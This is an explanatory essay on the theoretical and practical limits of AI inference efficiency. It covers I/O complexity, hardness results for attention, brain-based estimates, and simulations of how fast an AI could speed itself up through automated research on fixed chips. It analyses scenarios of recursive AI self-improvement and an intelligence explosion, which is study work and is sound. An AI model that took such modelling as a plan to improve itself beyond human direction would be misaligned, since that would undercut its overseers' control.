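The minimum depends on whether the software must calculate a fixed function or provide an ability, such as writing correct programs. Software that calculates a fixed function must give the same output as the original for every input, but it can use a different method. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. Many different functions could provide the same ability, since two models can both write a correct program without producing the same text.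 Researchers have proved minimums for some fixed functions, though many of the proofs rest on unproved assumptions, and there are only rough arguments for abilities.

### How much data a chip must move

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, studied a machine with a small fast memory and a large slow one. They treated running a program as a game with pebbles on a diagram of the calculation. Each point in the diagram is a value, with lines from the values it depends on. A red pebble means that the value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has four moves:

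1. Read: put a red pebble on a point that has a blue one.
2. Write: put a blue pebble on a point that has a red one.
3. Calculate: put a red pebble on a point if all the values it depends on have red pebbles.
4. Delete: remove any pebble.

The diagram can hold at most S red pebbles at once. The game starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and ends with blue pebbles on the outputs. The goal is to use as few reads and writes as possible.

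For multiplying two n × n matrices, the proof cuts the game into stretches of S reads and writes each. During one stretch, the player can work with at most about 2S values from outside it: the S already in fast memory and the S that arrive. That is enough for roughly S^(3/2) of the n³ multiplications. The game therefore needs about n³/S^(3/2) stretches, which gives

reads and writes ≥ about n³ / √S

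A chip with room for S numbers can use each number it reads in at most about √S multiplications, however fast its arithmetic is. If it has room for a million numbers, the limit is about a thousand multiplications per number read.

Decoding a single stream uses each weight only once per token, far short of a thousand. For a dense model whose weights don't fit in fast memory, memory bandwidth therefore sets a minimum decoding time, as long as the program calculates in the standard way.

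Savage points out in the lecture slides *Memory Hierachies II* that Hong and Kung's bound applies to one diagram, meaning one method of calculation, not to every method for the same function. For example, Strassen's method of multiplying matrices uses fewer multiplications than the standard method and has a different diagram with a lower floor.

For attention, researchers have proved something stronger. In attention, each token has a query, which the chip compares with the key of every token it can look at. The resulting scores determine how much each token's value contributes to the output. Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, proved that for N tokens, keys of d numbers each and room for M numbers in fast memory, the chip must move at least about

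N²d² / M

numbers, provided that M is at least d². FlashAttention, the standard attention kernel, already matches this up to a constant factor. With 100,000 tokens, 128 numbers per key and room for 100,000 numbers, the formula gives about 1.6 billion, whereas a program that wrote out the full table of scores would have to move 10 billion.

Saha and Ye also proved that Strassen-like methods can't beat the bound, although this part of the proof uses a special number system instead of the rounded decimals on real chips. An AI therefore probably won't find a way to cut the data movement of exact attention tenfold on long prompts. Smaller constant-factor gains can still be useful, and AlphaEvolve's 32% speed-up of FlashAttention is consistent with the theorem. The proof assumes that the program calculates every attention score, so it doesn't cover methods that skip some.

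### Does attention need every comparison?

For a prompt of n tokens, standard attention makes about n² comparisons. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) argued that no method can do much better. They showed that a much faster method would also quickly solve another problem that seems to need n² steps.

That problem takes two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s and asks whether any pair, one from each list, has at least t positions where both vectors have a 1. The proof uses one list as queries and the other as keys, scaled so that each extra shared 1 multiplies a token's weight by n². If no pair shares t ones, the n weights for a query add up to at most n × n^(2(t−1)), or n^(2t−1). If some pair does, its weight alone is at least n^(2t). Even a fairly inaccurate attention output therefore shows which case holds. This simplest version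 of the proof leaves out the last step of standard attention, which scales the weights to add up to one. Duman Keles and colleagues extended it to the standard form for exact results and for small percentage errors.

Alman and Song (2023) show in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that, when each key has about log n numbers, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √(log n). Once those numbers reach about √(log n), no algorithm can do so in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning n^1.99 or any other power below 2. Real models rarely meet the condition for the fast algorithm, according to *Support Basis* by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues.

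Both proofs leave open whether a fast algorithm could give a rough answer. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) answered most of this question. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The paper showed that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every input. The result also covers decoding. Even if a program first spends a long time organising the KV cache, it can't then handle each new token in much less than n steps and still guarantee a useful answer.

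### A refuted assumption

All of these time bounds assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which fell a month later. SETH concerns k-SAT, the version of the SAT problem in which the formula is a list of clauses with at most k variables each. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps, and SETH said that for large k no algorithm does substantially better. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published one that does. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give its running time as

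2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute SETH.

Whether the attention bounds survive depends on how their proofs use SETH. They use it through the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of 0–1 vectors contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. To turn a SAT formula into this problem, one splits its n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, holding 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. An algorithm that handled N vectors in N^1.5 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.75n) steps.

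Before October, that would have contradicted SETH, but it no longer does, because faster SAT algorithms now exist. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast SAT algorithm, but the reverse doesn't follow. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, note that earlier attention bounds, including Alman and Song's, hold if orthogonal vectors is hard, whether or not SETH is true. Haverbeck and colleagues' bounds build on Alman and Song's proof, so they probably hold under the same condition.

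The remaining assumption has been neither proved nor disproved, and the best known algorithm is only slightly faster than checking every pair, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The paper also proves, without any assumption, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates need close to n² gates to solve the problem. This is limited support, since real programs can run for many more layers. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) provides older evidence by connecting the assumption to two other problems on which researchers had made almost no progress.

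Still, confidence should be lower than it was a year ago, because the main reason to believe SETH was also that it had long resisted human effort. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another assumption in the same family. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a replacement that would again imply that orthogonal vectors is hard, but it is also unproved.

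Disproving the bounds would not automatically make attention faster. The new SAT algorithm shows that refuting a hypothesis can save little or no time. If the hidden constant in its exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a formula with 65,536 variables is exactly 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every combination. Another belief refuted in October was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. According to Chukhin, the first algorithm to refute it takes n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is about 1% fewer steps, before any overhead.

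Huang and Chen's own attention algorithm has the same difficulty in practice. It needs no assumption about the size of the numbers, and its running time is roughly

n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

where d is the number of entries in each key and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With four entries the exponent is 4/3, which for a million tokens means 10,000 times fewer steps than n². Attention heads in current models often have 128 entries. The exponent is then 1.97, and the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.5, before hidden overheads that probably exceed it.

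The bounds also leave a lot of room for practical speed-ups. They permit speed-ups by any constant factor, and they concern the worst possible input, which ordinary text may never resemble. Sparse attention can work well on real text without being guaranteed to work on every text, and Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that fast methods have to rely on patterns in the data.

Even less is known about the minimum computation for a whole model. Chukhin notes that nobody has proved, for any function in the large class called NP, that the size of its smallest circuit must grow faster than linearly with the size of the input. Nor has anyone proved that a particular trained network needs its billions of operations. A much smaller program might give identical outputs, though nobody knows how to find one.

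### Programs with no fastest version

Two general theorems seem to bear on how fast a program can get. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. For any degree of speed-up, such as going from T steps to log T, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by one that is at least that much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The replacement can itself be replaced by a faster program in the same way, and so on forever.

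This doesn't mean that an AI could keep speeding itself up. Blum constructed the functions for the proof, and there is no reason to think that predicting text is one of them. A model with a maximum text length also has only finitely many possible inputs, so all of them could be among the exceptions. The theorem also doesn't provide a general method for finding the faster programs.

Marcus Hutter's 2002 result seems to show the opposite. Hutter described a single program that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program for that problem. It searches through all possible mathematical proofs for ones showing that some other program solves the problem within a certain time, and it runs the best program found so far. Apart from the time spent computing these time limits, Hutter's program takes at most about five times as long as any program with such a proof, plus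 a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

The constant is too large for the method to be useful in practice. Searching all proofs up to 1,000 bits long means going through about 10^301 candidates, and a proof about a useful program would be far longer. The method also needs an exact specification of the problem, which exists for "give the same output as this network" but not for "be as good at research". Even if the search took no time, the theorem wouldn't establish how fast the best program is.

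### The argument from storage

Setting fixed functions aside, the knowledge a task requires seems to set a minimum size for any system that can do it. The system must store the unrelated facts it needs, and compression cannot shrink them below the information they contain. If a job requires 100 million independent facts of 100 bits each, the system needs at least 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, to store them.

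This is a minimum for memory, however, and it implies little about speed. Answering a question about one of those facts doesn't require reading the others. Picking out one of 100 million items takes 27 bits, and the fact itself takes another 100. An H100 needs about 0.4 milliseconds to read the full 1.25 gigabytes, and reading 127 bits would take a negligible fraction of that time. Mixtures of experts and Brunborg's lookup table of hints already take advantage of this.

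One objection is that reasoning is a skill rather than a list of facts, so a difficult step might use most of a model at once. Nobody has shown how much of a model a difficult step needs, but mixture-of-experts models suggest that it is well below all of it. For example, gpt-oss-20b uses about 17% of its parameters per token. These models vary which parameters they use for each token but not how many, so they don't show how low the share could go.

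### The argument from the brain

The human brain achieves human-level ability, so the minimum computation needed for that ability can't be higher than what the brain uses. But nobody knows how to count the brain's operations. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith found that estimates based on counting signals between neurons mostly ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain with the right software, and that needing more than 10^21 was unlikely.

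An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so by the middle estimate one chip computes about as fast as a brain. But a 70-billion-parameter model writing 146 tokens/s uses only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about one-fiftieth of that estimate. The comparison is therefore no evidence that current software does too much arithmetic when running a model, as opposed to training it.

The brain is also a poor guide to speed on a chip. It has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 1,250 H100s, and a single H100 would need 30 seconds to read that much data once. The brain avoids this transfer because each synapse stores its strength and does its work in the same place. The brain therefore shows that a certain amount of arithmetic can be enough, but not that a chip with separate memory could produce the result quickly.

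### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The brain looks much more efficient than AI at learning. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, built on this to estimate how much room software has left:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over a human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | Estimate of the brain's computation |
| Training GPT-6 | 10^29 FLOP | Assumes the same jump from GPT-4 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
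| Gap between them | 5 orders of magnitude | Assumes that both kinds of operation are equally useful |
| Room for improvement on the brain | 4–12 orders of magnitude | Guess |
| Total | 9–17, midpoint 13 | Sum of the two rows above |

The lifetime figure assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for roughly 30 years. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s instead, the gap could be 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the total 7 to 19. The GPT-6 figure was a projection made well before the model existed.

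Most of the total comes from the guess about improving on the brain. Six months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) set out what goes into such a guess:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of this size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
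| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones give 14. Forethought cut the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. It also replaced GPT-6 with a future AI that can fully automate AI research, which it assumed would take about 10^28 FLOP to train. That puts the AI 2 to 6 orders of magnitude behind human learning. Adding this gap to the range of 4 to 10 gives a revised total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

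The largest entry relies on a rule of thumb that language models train best with about 20 tokens per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, the brain has 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 pieces of data. By that rule, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller brain with more experience could have learned as much with far less computation. Forethought concedes that the brain may follow a different rule. The last entry fits awkwardly in the list, since better coordination makes a group more capable without reducing the computation needed to train any member.

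Forethought explicitly treats the total as room to increase ability with a fixed amount of training computation, not to reduce the computation needed for a fixed ability. The second reading would imply that a model that takes 10^29 FLOP to train could be matched with thirteen orders of magnitude less, or 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could do in five seconds. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 40 million parameters on 40 million tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 80 megabytes, too little to store the 100 million facts in the example above, let alone all the knowledge in a frontier model.

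The 13 orders of magnitude also do not measure serial speed. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable but thinking only four times faster. By that estimate, nearly all of the gain goes into more copies and greater capability.

### How much weight can the estimate bear?

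Past progress has been much smaller. Forethought itself raises the objection that the best-documented gain, for training GPT-2, was two orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much larger ones. Estimates for bigger models are higher. Ho reports a 20,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude, but this figure relies on a long extrapolation. Forethought replies that some of its factors, such as freedom from the brain's physical constraints, might be even larger than its upper figures. That is possible, but it is also a guess.

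Another objection is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves that out, much as the training figures for DistilBERT leave out the training of BERT. The size of the genome partly answers this objection. Anything the brain inherits from evolution has to pass through the genome, which Forethought puts at no more than about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A learning algorithm of that size would be easy to copy once someone found it, but finding it could still take an enormous amount of computation.

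Part of the gap of five orders of magnitude may also arise because a frontier model learns far more facts and languages than any person does. A model that learned only what one researcher knows might need much less training, even with the same algorithm.

Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Forethought describes the distance to the limits as a massive remaining uncertainty. The estimate makes it hard to argue that training software is already near its limit, since people learn from vastly less data than models do, but it is not a good reason to prefer 13 orders of magnitude to 7.

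The comparison with the brain is also weaker for an AI confined to its present chips. Forethought notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which a purely software-based process can't do, and that AI chips have their own constraints, such as access to memory. An algorithm as efficient as the brain's might need every connection to be active at once. It could then take very few operations to train but still run slowly on a chip that has to fetch its weights from memory.

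## How far could AI speed itself up on a fixed set of chips?

Suppose an AI takes four months to double its own speed. If the next doubling needs the same amount of work, the AI finishes it in two months, the one after that in one month, and so on. When the first doubling takes a time T, k doublings take

total time = T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(k−1)) = T × (2 − 1/2^(k−1))

The total time for k doublings is always less than 2T, and the speed rises by a factor of 2^k. Six doublings make the AI 64 times faster and forty-three make it about nine trillion times faster, but both take just under eight months. Under this assumption, time is hardly a constraint, and the AI's final speed depends on how many doublings it can make before it hits a limit.

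### Counting the doublings

Chen's ordinary PyTorch program makes a convenient starting point. It ran Qwen-2.5-7B on an H100 at 59 tokens/s, or 27% of the hardware ceiling.

| Source of speed | Largest gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better execution, from 27% to 100% of the ceiling | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 4× | 2.0 |
| Speculative decoding at 80% acceptance | 5× | 2.3 |
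| All three multiplied | 74× | 6.2 |
| Thirteen orders of magnitude | 10^13 | 43 |

The first three together would bring Qwen to about 4,400 tokens/s if their speedups multiplied fully, but they would probably fall well short of that. With CUDA Graphs, Chen's program took 11.8 milliseconds per token, of which reading the weights and cache should account for only 4.6. If 4-bit weights cut the reading to about 1.2 milliseconds and left the other delays unchanged, the program would run 1.4 times faster, not four times. Drafting time also cuts the fivefold gain from speculative decoding to little more than twofold.

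Six doublings is not a hard limit either, because at 90% acceptance the cap on tokens per pass rises from five to ten, which adds another. But a company's own servers would usually have less room for improvement than Chen's program did at the start, since the company's engineers have already used many of these methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvements to OpenAI's serving system came to about half a doubling.

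The 43 doublings in the last row are Davidson and colleagues' guess about ability, not speed. Greenblatt estimates that 20 such doublings would double thinking speed only twice. At that ratio, all 43 would bring slightly more than four doublings of speed.

### When does each doubling take less time than the last?

The opening arithmetic is too generous because it assumes that software never gets harder to improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, drops this assumption. In its simplest example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and every paper adds the same small amount of progress. After enough papers, the software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run twice as many AIs. Two versions of the example differ only in how quickly the research gets harder:

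| Doubling | Papers needed, version A | Time | Papers needed, version B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both versions. In version A, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In version B, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so progress accelerates. Taken literally, version B reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

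The returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling all past research makes the software four times better. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as large a workforce does it, so

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

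When r is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. Version A corresponds to an r of 0.63 and version B to 1.7. The halving in the opening arithmetic would require an infinite r.

The table below assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant:

| r | Each doubling takes | Six doublings | 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 14 months | about 85,000 years |
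| 1 | as long as the last | 6 months | 43 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 4.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 | 37% less | 2.5 months | 2.7 months |

If software has room for only six doublings, the AI ends up 64 times faster whatever the value of r, though r determines whether this takes a few months or more than a year. With room for 43 doublings, r determines whether the AI ever gets near the limit.

### Is r above 1?

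Researchers estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research on it grew. Forethought gathered estimates by Epoch AI for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Game-playing AI, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant of these and ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson thought the value for AI was higher, perhaps 1 to 4, because these studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for an AI on fixed hardware, because all the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and better chips.

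Later work hasn't settled which side of 1 the value lies on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses on the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which is closer to the question of speed than training efficiency is. By Tadepalli's baseline figures, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. In logarithms this gives

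r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

so a doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than it needs to keep going. The yearly gain is also very uncertain. At 1.5-fold a year, r would be about 0.5, and at 7.5-fold it would be about 2.3.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's higher estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and find that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, AI progress would be ten times faster than today. Reaching that speed would take eight or nine doublings, more than the six counted above, so much of the gain would have to come from better algorithms.

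This calculation depends strongly on a second parameter, λ, which describes how much a bigger workforce speeds up research. Chan and colleagues use a value of 1.4, so twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times faster. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

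### Simulating the whole process

r can't stay constant for long, because it has to fall to zero when no further improvement is possible. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulated the process with a limit included. The simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. A company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, and the number of chips stays the same.

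| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the effect of more parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input plays a similar role to λ. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times faster. The small effect reflects duplicated work and the fixed supply of computing power for experiments. After each doubling of software, the simulation updates the time for the next one:

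next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

It also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the limit.

With the median inputs, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so this speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The second doubling is only 3% shorter than the first. After a sixth of the doublings available before the limit, r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, and progress starts to slow.

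Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Amount of recent AI progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Here a year of AI progress includes the gains from buying more chips, which Forethought assumes are half of the total. An AI with fixed chips therefore needs six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

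The distance to the limit has a large effect on these results. Forethought samples it uniformly from 6 to 16 years of progress, so in 40% of runs the limit is less than ten years away and ten years of progress is impossible, whatever the other inputs. The 18% chance comes entirely from the other 60% of runs, so it would rise to 30% if we knew the limit was more than ten years away. By contrast, doubling the initial speed-up makes progress twice as fast but doesn't change where it ends.

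The six doublings from better execution, smaller weights and speculative decoding would not take this process very far. At three months per doubling, they equal 18 months of software progress, or nine months of overall progress. With the median inputs and a limit six doublings away, the simulation's formula reaches that limit in about 11 weeks. Three years of overall progress would take 24 doublings, so a software explosion of the kind Forethought describes depends on algorithmic progress.

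### How solid are the inputs?

Forethought calls its simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. The median r of 1.2 shows why:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
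| No more easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before the process starts | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate from data on research effort and efficiency. The second step doubles it, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that step, the same adjustments would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

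Forethought also estimated r for running efficiency alone and got 1 to 2, without adjusting for fixed hardware. Applying the table's two hardware reductions (from 4 to 3, then to 1.7) lowers this to between 0.4 and 0.8. By this measure, if an AI only reduced the compute it needs to run, each doubling of efficiency would probably take longer than the last.

The historical data may also overstate software's contribution, because they probably include the gains from larger scale that Epoch AI describes, which mostly stop when the chips are fixed. Chan and colleagues add that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors of published papers. This could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on which papers count as part of the field.

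Other factors that the estimates omit would raise r. Most estimates cover only the main training run, although much recent progress has come from improvements made after that stage. AI researchers might also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. But according to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubt that the process would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or 3.3 doublings.

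*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) raises a different objection, that equations like these treat improvement as continuous, when a real AI has to finish one round of improvement before it can use the result in the next. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, speed can't become infinite in a finite time, however much the AI gains in each round. Ord expects rounds to get shorter for a while, then settle at a fast but steady pace until the AI approaches its limit.

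If every round takes at least a week and doubles the AI's speed, the 43 doublings in the opening calculation take at least 43 weeks, however quickly the AI thinks. Rewriting inference code may allow rounds that short. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, so 43 doublings at one per model would take almost 11 years. If each model were ten times as fast as the last, 13 models would be enough, which would take a little over three years.

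Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. Forethought tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, and the results hardly changed. However, that version assumes that training time has no minimum, which Ord doubts.

### Faster thought, more copies or a better model

If software becomes twice as efficient, an AI company can run each copy faster, run more copies or run a more capable model. Forethought's figures imply that faster thinking helps research more than extra copies do. Having 30 times as many researchers would speed up software progress 2.8 times, while making each one think 30 times faster would speed it up 5.5 times. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, while faster researchers also sooner finish steps that have to happen in order.

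Extra speed for one copy comes at the expense of many others, though. In the earlier example, eight H100s could run a 70-billion-parameter model as one copy at 146 tokens/s, 64 copies at 90 or 256 copies at 41. With Forethought's weights, the relative pace of research is

pace = (speed per copy)^0.5 × (number of copies)^0.3

The 64 copies then make progress about 2.7 times as fast as the single copy, and the 256 copies about 2.8 times as fast. Quadrupling the number of copies adds almost nothing because each one runs at less than half the speed. An AI planning its own research might therefore choose a medium batch size over either extreme.

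Copies may not be scarce anyway. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. If an AI that matched human experts needed no more computing power than current models, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction.

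A more capable AI can do things that extra copies of a weaker one can't. Tadepalli points out that standard models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. Better efficiency gives the AI more labour for the tasks it can already do, but the humans doing the remaining tasks still limit the pace of research. Better capability lets the AI take on new tasks, though without efficiency gains the same amount of AI labour has to cover more of them.

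In this model, a self-sustaining explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. At that rate, returns are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both met the threshold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on the chosen input ranges, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

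The rate of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest gains produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest gains did.

### If the chips don't stay fixed

An AI that had used up its software gains could turn to designing chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. They base this on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every 12 months. A design that needs new manufacturing methods takes longer, since factories have to adopt those methods first. If it also needs better lithography machines, which print the circuits, ASML has to build the machines and factories have to install them.

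Hardware research has paid off better than software research in the past. Each doubling of research on chips has brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar, though Davidson and colleagues expect less from extra thinking alone. Their rough estimates for each stage of automation are:

| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Total room for growth in effective compute |
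|---|---|---|
| Software research | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip research | 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip research, and chip production | 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

The current way of making chips allows only about two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement from chip research. The rest would require approaching a physical limit on how little energy a calculation can use.

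Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that a fast software explosion would slow down after about three orders of magnitude, and that hardware would then drive growth, slower at first and very fast later. New chips would also make some further software gains possible.

Software could improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. An AI that went through six software doublings in two months would then wait about a year for its stock of chips to double. If the new chips were the same as the old ones, it could run twice as many copies, but each copy would think no faster.

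## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the process earlier?

Finding a better algorithm usually takes experiments, which need chips to run. A researcher has to train a model with a new training method to see whether it works. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster may have a thousand times as many ideas in a day, but its chips train models no faster than before.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation accounts for a shortage of compute only loosely. Each doubling of the number of AI researchers speeds up research by the same percentage, however many there already are, so the pace has no maximum. The objection is that the pace does have a maximum, which a software feedback loop might reach early.

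### Thinking and testing on the same chips

On a fixed set of chips, AI systems doing research compete with their own experiments for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments, and only 10% on the final training runs of released models. The paper also quotes OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share must have started at 1% or less.

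Experiments also compete with customer demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. An AI company with no new chips would have to meet any extra demand through better software or by taking chips from research.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe this kind of shortage with a production function that has constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

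Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, including AI labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter compared with labour, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), and more labour always helps. When ρ is below 0, each input needs the other, and extra labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments beyond a certain point.

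Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Unlimited AI labour could then make research at most 32 times faster. The formula gives these speed-ups for smaller amounts of labour:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
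| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 1,000,000× | 5.6× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no limit |

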